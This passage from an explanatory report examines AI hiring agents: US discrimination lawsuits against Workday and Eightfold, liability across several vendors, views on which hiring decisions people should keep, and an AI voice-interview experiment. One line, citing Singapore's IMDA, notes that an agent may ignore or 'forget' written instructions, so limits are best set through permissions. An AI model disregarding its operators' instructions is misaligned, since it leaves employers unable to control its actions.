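| EU AI Act | No specific test, but the provider must look for bias | Finding and correcting bias |
| California's employment rules | No | Evidence for or against the employer |
| Illinois | No | Helping the employer avoid a discriminatory effect |
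| Connecticut | No | Evidence the state commission may consider |

### What the federal retreat leaves in place

US courts call adverse impact "disparate impact". Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that on 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement. The order covers the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment-discrimination law. The EEOC had also deleted its guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring software.

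Applicants can still sue over adverse impact, because Congress wrote it into the main federal law on employment discrimination in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. The order also doesn't stop states from enforcing their own laws.

Applicants lose a powerful ally in the EEOC, which can investigate an employer and demand its records, while a rejected applicant usually sees only a rejection email. But the practical loss may be smaller than that suggests. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had never itself sued over an employer's use of AI, even before the order. It had instead filed a brief supporting Derek Mobley's private lawsuit against Workday.

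### Can a vendor be the employer's agent?

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites from 2017 onwards and that every employer rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later.

Workday was not going to employ Mobley, so the first dispute was whether he could sue it. Federal discrimination law defines an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf, so the alleged agent here is Workday, not its software. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the claim to proceed. Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates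 or advancing them to an interview.

Workday argued that it was only a software vendor and that the law did not cover it. It said the word "agent" in the law makes employers liable for what their agents do but doesn't make the agents themselves liable. It also said that any gap in the law was for legislators to fix.

Lin tested this argument with an extreme hypothetical case. A vendor deliberately builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know this. The employers don't intend to discriminate, so if the vendor can't be liable as an agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

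The court rejected three other arguments against Workday. It found that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't shown that the company found workers for employers. He also hadn't adequately alleged that Workday meant to discriminate, or that it had aided and abetted discrimination under California law. The ruling doesn't establish that Workday's software is biased, because at that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

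### The age-discrimination collective

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over, who could then choose to join his age claim. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she explained that this first step requires little more than a plausible claim that the applicants are in a similar position. A stricter review follows once the parties have exchanged evidence.

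To prove adverse impact, the applicants must show a significant difference between groups, identify a specific practice and show that it caused the difference. Lin reasoned that evidence about Workday's system could address all three for everyone at once, even though employers gave its results different weight and applicants had different qualifications.

Workday objected that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", but customers can turn it off or ignore it. Lin answered that Mobley's claim covers software that participates in the decision, not only software that rejects people automatically. On that reasoning, a vendor can still face the claim when a recruiter makes the final choice.

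More than 15,000 people have since joined the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group, saying there was no evidence that its AI had scored the people in it.

Workday also opposed the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which it said could cover millions of applicants at hundreds of employers. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The three disputed features came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer configures them separately. Mills reports that the hearing on breaking up the age collective is due on 9 March 2027. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Columbus' BIN 1230, also puts the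 class-action hearing in March.

Workday's point about configuration has some merit. When Bommasani and colleagues studied another vendor, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one position in ten and none in most of the others. If Workday's features behave similarly, the question of adverse impact may not have the same answer for every applicant. But breaking up the collective would leave applicants to sue individually, and a single applicant could hardly afford the statistical analysis needed to prove adverse impact.

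### The June 2026 ruling

On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's employment-discrimination law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday wanted its liability to depend on whether its customers were liable. Lin rejected this. Under California law, a company that carries out regulated hiring activities for an employer is directly liable for its own conduct.

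She also accepted that the law could protect applicants outside California, because the alleged misconduct took place at Workday's headquarters in the state. According to HR Dive, Workday did not dispute that it designed, trained and operated the tools in California. Applicants in other states may therefore be able to use California law against a California-based vendor, even if their own state offers less protection.

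Another part of the ruling concerns a plaintiff who survived cancer and has asthma. She alleges that the software can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. The alleged behavior resembles that of the hypothetical agent that drops everyone with an employment gap, but here the affected group is disabled people, whom New York's audit wouldn't count.

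Maatman and colleagues report that Lin dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a new theory that Workday was liable as the employer of its own staff. She dismissed both because the plaintiffs hadn't obtained permission to add them, so she did not rule on their merits.

### Who can see the evidence?

The plaintiffs in the Workday case asked for the company's own bias tests but didn't get them. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a May 2026 ruling in which a magistrate judge found that lawyer-client confidentiality protected the test data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, and the tests were done for the purpose of legal advice. Workday had said publicly in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but the judge held that merely mentioning the tests didn't waive confidentiality.

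The article advises companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction for this reason. That is sensible advice for a defendant, but it means applicants and customers may hear that a vendor tests its product without learning the results. The same protection might not apply to continuous monitoring, because an employer that checks for bias every day to run its hiring properly has a business purpose. An employer that wants credit for its tests in California or Connecticut will also probably have to disclose them.

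The plaintiffs also asked Workday for its customers' applicant data. The judge denied the request because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday had a legal right to demand the data from its customers. Some of those customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to work it out.

### Are applicant scores consumer reports?

In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's profiles and scores of applicants are consumer reports, like the background checks employers buy from outside agencies. This argument does not require them to prove bias. Mills summarises the complaint as one about inadequate disclosure.

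The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act defines a consumer report broadly enough to include information about someone's character or personal characteristics that an agency supplies for use in an employment decision. An employer must tell the applicant and get written permission before obtaining a report. If it plans to reject the applicant because of the report, it must first provide a copy and a description of the applicant's rights. The applicant can then dispute errors with the agency.

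If the theory succeeded and applied to the invented vacancy, the 2,264 applicants whom the agent rejected would see their reports before the rejection became final, so anyone whose CV the software had misread could object in time. The law also allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, so ignoring these duties for all 2,264 could cost about $226,000 to $2.3 million. The applicants wouldn't need to show that any group did worse than another.

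The difficult question is whether the vendor counts as a reporting agency. A credit bureau gathers information about people and sells reports to others, whereas a vendor can argue that it only supplies software that employers use to evaluate their own applicants. Eightfold has denied the allegations and said that its platform uses data that candidates share or customers provide, and that it doesn't scrape social media. The data's source would matter to the outcome, but it might also matter that Eightfold's software turns the data into a new assessment of the person.

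### When several companies' parts make one decision

A hiring agent can combine a CV reader from one company, a language model from another and a scoring system from a third, with cut-offs that the employer sets. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that bias can come from how these parts interact, even if each part seems fair by itself.

In the employment-gap example, the CV reader records parental leave as an unexplained gap, the scoring system deducts points for gaps, and the employer sets a cut-off that nobody with the deduction can reach. The CV reader extracts dates equally well from both groups' CVs, the scoring system gives identical CVs the same score under any name, and the employer applies one cut-off to everybody. But group B has more career breaks, so its impact ratio at CV scoring is 0.90.

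Either correcting the CV reader or ending the deduction would remove much of the difference, and lowering the cut-off might also reduce it. Each company can therefore truthfully blame another company's decision. A court could still hold the employer liable for the result, but that wouldn't establish which part to change.

Sharma and Molamohammadi write that employers carry most of the legal responsibility but can't inspect the vendor's algorithms, and that vendors, who control the algorithms, see little of how customers use them. New York's law makes this problem worse by putting every duty on the employer, and vendors can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. The law also doesn't make clear what counts as "the tool" when several components work together, so an audit could cover a single stage and miss the larger gap across the whole process.

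The paper also claims that no single company could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperated. That seems too pessimistic. An employer with complete records can measure the outcome of each stage without opening any vendor's code, and in the invented vacancy those records would point to CV scoring. The employer could then send test CVs with and without parental leave through that stage, and ask each vendor for its component's output. The paper reviews existing research and laws, so it doesn't show that such an investigation would fail.

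Getting the vendor to cooperate is harder, and the employer has the most power to do so before signing the contract. The employer can require applicant-level results from every stage, notice of changes to any component, and help with audits and legal claims. It can also ask the vendor to pay some of the cost if the software discriminates, but even if the vendor agrees, the applicant can still sue the employer.

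## Which decisions should remain with people?

Even where the law lets an agent reject applicants, the employer has to decide whether to allow it. There are three main views. Under the human-decision view, a person makes every adverse decision. Under the plain-requirements view, the agent may reject people who fail a clear, job-related requirement, but people set the criteria, judge the doubtful cases and decide who gets an offer. Under the evidence-first view, an employer shouldn't count human review as a safeguard until someone has shown that it works.

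### A person for every adverse decision

On the human-decision view, an employer owes every rejected applicant a person's attention, even if software would have reached the same result. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) reviews the arguments for human oversight and calls it "a normative and political choice" that a society might keep making even if machines could do the overseeing. The paper gives three reasons for human oversight: a person can correct errors and bias, answer for the decision, and take account of individual circumstances.

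The evidence on whether human reviewers correct an AI's bias is mixed, because they often defer to the AI or add biases of their own. The argument that people should decide because they can be held accountable doesn't depend on that evidence. Software can't compensate anyone, and the threat of a penalty doesn't deter it, so a person should be responsible for the outcome. In hiring, this argument is more moral than legal, since the employer is usually liable whether or not a person reviewed the application.

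Corrêa and colleagues illustrate the argument from circumstances with a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that the student has been caring for siblings. A recruiter might similarly understand why someone left work for three years. But the teacher learned the reason by asking, and a recruiter who only reads the CV may never find out. Empathy can also lead recruiters to favour applicants whose lives resemble their own.

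A right to be heard would therefore require more than having a person read the applications. The employer would have to tell applicants why it planned to reject them and consider their replies before deciding. In the invented vacancy, 2,264 people were rejected before the shortlist. If a tenth of them replied and each reply took 15 minutes to consider, that would add about 57 hours to the 113 hours of reading.

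The view that people should make hiring decisions is hardest to defend when human review is a formality. A recruiter who approves a rejection every three seconds doesn't give candidates the attention that supporters of this view think they deserve.

### Plain requirements for the agent, judgement for people

The case for the plain-requirements view rests on the difference between rules and standards. A rule, such as "has a driving licence", gives the same answer whoever applies it, while applying a standard, such as "communicates well with customers", takes judgement. If an agent handles the rules, it treats every candidate the same way and recruiters have more time for the standards.

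The closest official support comes from the ICO, which concludes that a yes-or-no "kill question" doesn't produce a "decision". The rules on automated decisions therefore don't apply, but applicants who fail the question still don't get the job.

The view also depends on the requirement being necessary. An employer can turn almost any preference into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the applicant has a degree, and a bad rule applied consistently excludes every suitable person who fails it. This is why supporters want people to set the criteria.

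A hiring process that uses a language model can easily move from rules to judgement without anyone noticing. If an applicant ticks "no licence", the software applies a rule. But if the agent reads a CV, finds no mention of a licence and concludes that the person doesn't have one, it has made an inference that could be wrong.

### No reliance on review without evidence

Green (2021) makes the best-known argument for the evidence-first view in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of algorithms, mainly in government. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement when the software produces a result, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score. He found that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them.

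Organisations often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. Critics then find it harder to oppose the system, and when it causes harm, the organisation and its vendor can blame the employee who approved the result. One appeal of the human-decision view is that a person answers for each decision, but on Green's account that person may be a junior recruiter who had no say in buying the agent.

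Green doesn't conclude that software should run alone. He would first ask how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the software is:

| | Little need for discretion | Much need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy software** | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | People only |
| **More trustworthy software** | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |

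If people and software are to work together, Green wants experiments first with lay people and then with the professionals who will use the system, followed by monitoring. The agency would publish its justification, which the public or an elected body would have to approve before the agency could use the system.

Employers would have to adapt this, because applicants don't elect anyone to a company's board. A works council, through which employees in some European countries influence company decisions, might be the closest substitute, but it represents people who already work at the company. Green's standard of trustworthiness also requires transparency about the source code, training data and development process, which would rule out most commercial hiring agents built on closed models.

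A stronger objection to Green's default is that he would leave the decision to people when evidence is missing, without asking for the same proof that people decide well. Recruiters in the European experiment described earlier were biased even without AI. An employer that takes evidence seriously should test its recruiters working without AI as well as its agent.

### An AI interviewed and people decided

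Jabarian and Henkel's voice-interview experiment took place in a setting much like the invented vacancy. Their partner, PSG Global Solutions, recruits entry-level customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 it received 70,884 applications and found 67,056 of them eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

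Human and AI interviewers used the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, including shifts, career goals and experience. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores, and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applications assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
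|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI group received about ten more offers per 1,000 applications. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews.

One possible explanation is that the AI collected better information. It covered ten or more topics in half of its interviews, while human interviewers did so in a quarter of theirs. Human interviewers also ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI ended about 7% early for this reason. Some applicants may therefore have received offers because the AI let them finish the interview.

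Recruiters may also have judged the AI's interviews more generously. They gave fewer low scores and more medium ones to people the AI had interviewed. They were also assessing interviews they had not conducted, unlike recruiters in the human group. About 56% of offers in the AI group led to at least a month's employment, compared with 53% in the human group. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report that the productivity of the people hired did not fall. This suggests that generosity was not the whole explanation for the extra offers, since it should have sent them to weaker candidates.

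About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical faults disrupted another 7%. In the invented vacancy, where 562 people reach the voice interview, that would be about 67. Interviewing them all in person for 15 minutes each would take about 17 hours. If the employer offered no alternative, it would lose them for reasons unrelated to the job. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters also needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, so the AI saved less time than the number of automated interviews suggests.

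The experiment is good evidence that an AI can gather information for a human decision, but it didn't test letting an AI decide. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign the AI's interviews to either a person or an AI for the decision. Even then, they wouldn't know how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

The firm also did little screening before the interview, so about 95% of applications qualified for one. In the invented vacancy, 1,838 people are rejected before that stage. The results can't justify those rejections. Arguably, they support interviewing more people before turning anyone down, since an employer with an inexpensive interviewer can afford to do so.

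A month's employment is a short test, and Zhao and Wei caution that one provider, labour market and type of job may not represent others. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian thinks voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. He took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended.

### What do applicants want?

Among the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI. This is limited evidence of support, because they knew a person would make the hiring decision. The procedure may also have favoured the AI, because anyone who hadn't chosen in time got a call from the voice agent, which explained how it worked and then asked them to choose. People who chose the AI had lower test scores on average, so some may have hoped it would be easier on them.

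In the two main groups, applicants interviewed by the AI were about as willing to recommend the firm as those interviewed by a person. They found the AI less natural to talk to, but only 3.3% of them reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of the other group. These answers come from a survey with a 14% response rate.

British job seekers seem less willing to let software decide. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), commissioned by the ICO, draws on focus groups with 33 people who had recently applied for jobs. Some saw a benefit in light filtering at an early stage, and some thought at first that software might be fairer than people. But all of them reacted strongly against fully automated decisions. They believed software lacked common sense and could not read between the lines as people can.

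They also wanted to know when employers used automation, what data it processed and how it reached decisions. Most assumed it was already common, but nobody could remember an employer mentioning it in an application. One person suspected automation because a rejection came so quickly.

The study can't show how common these opinions are, because the researchers deliberately included many people from disadvantaged groups, and one of the study's four groups consisted mostly of people with negative attitudes. The ICO later summarised the study as showing that people were "generally comfortable" with automated CV filtering. The research summary is less positive, reporting mixed views about where automation is appropriate.

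Larger surveys have similar findings but provide little detail about individual hiring steps. Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* cites a Totaljobs survey in which 62% of 2,002 UK workers felt uncomfortable applying where AI drives the entire process. It also cites a survey in which 29% of job seekers said they would drop out if they thought an employer overused AI.

In an experiment described in *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, an employer invited all 4,323 applicants for four real jobs to an AI interview. Only 1,108 completed it, so about three-quarters of the applicants dropped out before anyone had judged their answers. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, so many people may have objected to the length rather than the AI.

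These findings fit the plain-requirements view fairly well for early filtering, but they favour the human-decision view for rejections that depend on judgement. Applicants' preferences aren't enough to decide the question, however, because applicants can't easily tell whether a recruiter or an agent would have treated them more fairly.

### How organisations draw the line

In its framework for AI agents, Singapore's IMDA asks organisations to sort actions by risk, considering how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and whether they could undo it. The risk rises with more autonomy, a more complex task or an outside vendor whose system the organisation can't inspect. A hiring agent bought from a vendor would rate as risky on most of these points. But IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale".

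In one of the framework's case studies, the automation company Dayos applies these ideas to an agent that handles its staff's IT requests. The company scored each type of request on the severity of an error, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between systems, an engineer must approve the agent's solution. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

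An employer could sort hiring actions in the same way, but it also has to consider whether anyone would notice a mistake. An employee whose password still doesn't work will complain immediately, and Dayos's agent keeps adjusting until the employee is satisfied. An applicant whose CV was misread by a hiring agent gets a rejection and has no way to tell that anything went wrong.

IMDA recommends enforcing such limits through the system's permissions where possible, because an agent may ignore or "forget" a written instruction. An employer that wants people to approve rejections should therefore block the agent from sending them, not just tell it to ask first.

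In the UK, the ICO's guidance *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* counts shortlisting, interview recommendations and rejections as decisions with significant effects. For each, the ICO lets employers choose between meaningful human involvement and the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

The two approaches can conflict because IMDA looks mainly at the consequences of an action, while the ICO looks at whether the software evaluated the person. If an applicant lacks a required licence, a person would approve the rejection email under IMDA's advice, because the employer can't unsend it. The ICO wouldn't treat the result of a yes-or-no licence question as a decision.

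Official guidance on agents is still developing. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the evidence will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. EU data-protection authorities will focus their 2027 joint enforcement action on automated recruitment, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### Five criteria

An employer can combine these approaches by asking five questions about each action:

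- **Severity:** How much could an error cost the applicant, and how many people could it affect?
- **Reversibility:** Could the employer fully undo the action, and for how long?
- **Visibility:** Would the applicant or the employer notice an error without looking for it?
- **Contestability:** Would the applicant know the reason and be able to answer it in time?
- **Human advantage:** Do people, or people working with the agent, make measurably better decisions than the agent alone?

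The first four show how much protection an action needs, and the fifth shows whether a human reviewer can provide it. If an action is severe, hard to reverse and hard to contest, but reviewers don't improve it, adding reviewers won't solve the problem, so the employer would have to change the process or stop using the agent for that action.

To measure human advantage, the employer could take a random set of past applications and have two experienced recruiters agree on the right result for each without seeing the agent's verdict. An ordinary reviewer would then assess the same applications at the usual speed, with the agent's verdict shown. If this reviewer rightly overruled the agent in 7% of applications and wrongly in 2%, the employer would need about 280 applications for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. At three minutes per application, the three people would spend 42 hours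 in total, compared with the 113 hours needed to review every rejection in one vacancy.

This test treats the experienced recruiters' judgement as correct, so it can't reveal a bias they share with the reviewer. The employer should also compare the results by group, though that would take more files.

### Six decisions in the invented vacancy

In this version of the vacancy, the job includes visiting customers by car, and 40 applicants answer "no" when the form asks whether they have a driving licence. The ratings are judgements, and the last column is the least certain.

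| Action | Severity | Can the employer undo it? | Would anyone notice an error? | Can the applicant contest it? | Are people better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | High, affects everyone | Easily before the vacancy opens | Seldom | Rarely | Probably |
| Outreach | Low per person | Partly | Not those left out | No | Unknown |
| Rejection for a missing licence | High | Until the post is filled | Yes, if the email gives the reason | Easily | Probably not |
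| Rejection on a low score | High | Until the post is filled | Seldom | With difficulty | Mixed evidence |
| Interview scoring | High if the score decides | Yes, if the recording exists | Only if someone listens | Partly | Unknown |
| Offer | High | Hardly, once accepted | Partly, after the person starts | Rarely | Unknown |

The three views lead to different answers:

| Action | Human-decision view | Plain-requirements view | Evidence-first view |
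|---|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Agent may draft | People decide | People decide and justify each requirement |
| Outreach | Agent may act | People set the search, agent sends | Agent may act if tests show whom it misses |
| Rejection for a missing licence | Person decides | Agent decides | Agent decides, once tested |
| Rejection on a low score | Person decides | Person decides, at least in doubtful cases | No use of the score until tests support it |
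| Interview scoring | Agent may score, person decides | Agent may score, person decides | No use of the score until tests support it |
| Offer | Person decides | Person decides | Person decides |

**Setting requirements** is the easiest case for human control, because one short check of the requirements protects every applicant. The view that people should decide each rejection gives only weak support for this check, because writing a requirement doesn't reject anyone by itself. But a recruiter could read every rejection carefully and still apply a requirement that the agent invented.

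Reviewing rejections also misses problems in **outreach**, because someone the agent never contacts hasn't applied and so can't be rejected. The agent can safely send routine messages, since an unwanted one does little harm. But a search that systematically misses one group can shape the whole pool of applicants, so people should approve the search filters and check who was left out.

The views differ most clearly over the missing licence. A reviewer who sees only the answer "no" can't improve on the rule. It would be more useful to ask applicants to confirm the answer, and to give the reason in the rejection email so that someone who ticked the wrong box can reply.

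There is still a reason to have a person decide these cases. Suppose one of the 40 can't drive because of epilepsy but could reach customers by taxi. Disability law may require the employer to consider such an adjustment, and a fixed rule can't do that. Reading all 40 files would take only two hours. The employer could instead ask on the form whether applicants need an adjustment and send everyone who answers "yes" to a recruiter.

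**Rejection on a low score** is the decision where the choice of view most affects how much people must read. On the human-decision view, they would read all 2,264 rejected files. On the plain-requirements view, they could skip the applicants who failed a clear requirement. If 900 did, people would still read the other 1,364 files, which would take about 68 hours. Referring only scores near the cut-off would save more time but miss the agent's mistakes on applicants it scored far below the cut-off.

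An employer that follows Green would first have to show that the score identifies people who can do the job, and then that reviewers improve on it. Hiring more reviewers would not be enough. Without that evidence, he would by default have people assess the applications themselves. Reading all 2,400 would take about 120 hours, only slightly longer than reviewing the rejections. Since the extra time is small, an employer that thinks people should make these decisions might do better to have them read the CVs before they see any score.

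For **interview scoring**, the Philippine experiment supports letting the agent ask the questions, but not letting it reject the 426 people with low scores. An employer could follow the experiment and have a recruiter assess all 562 interviews. This would take about 56 hours at six minutes each, which allows for the slower review of AI interviews. The recruiter would need the recording or transcript, since a score alone would give them little to judge.

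Under all three views, a person decides who gets the **offer**, partly because choosing one finalist means turning down another. This decision also takes the least work to leave with people, since only 136 candidates remain. The employer usually finds out about a bad hire within months but never learns how well the other finalists would have done.
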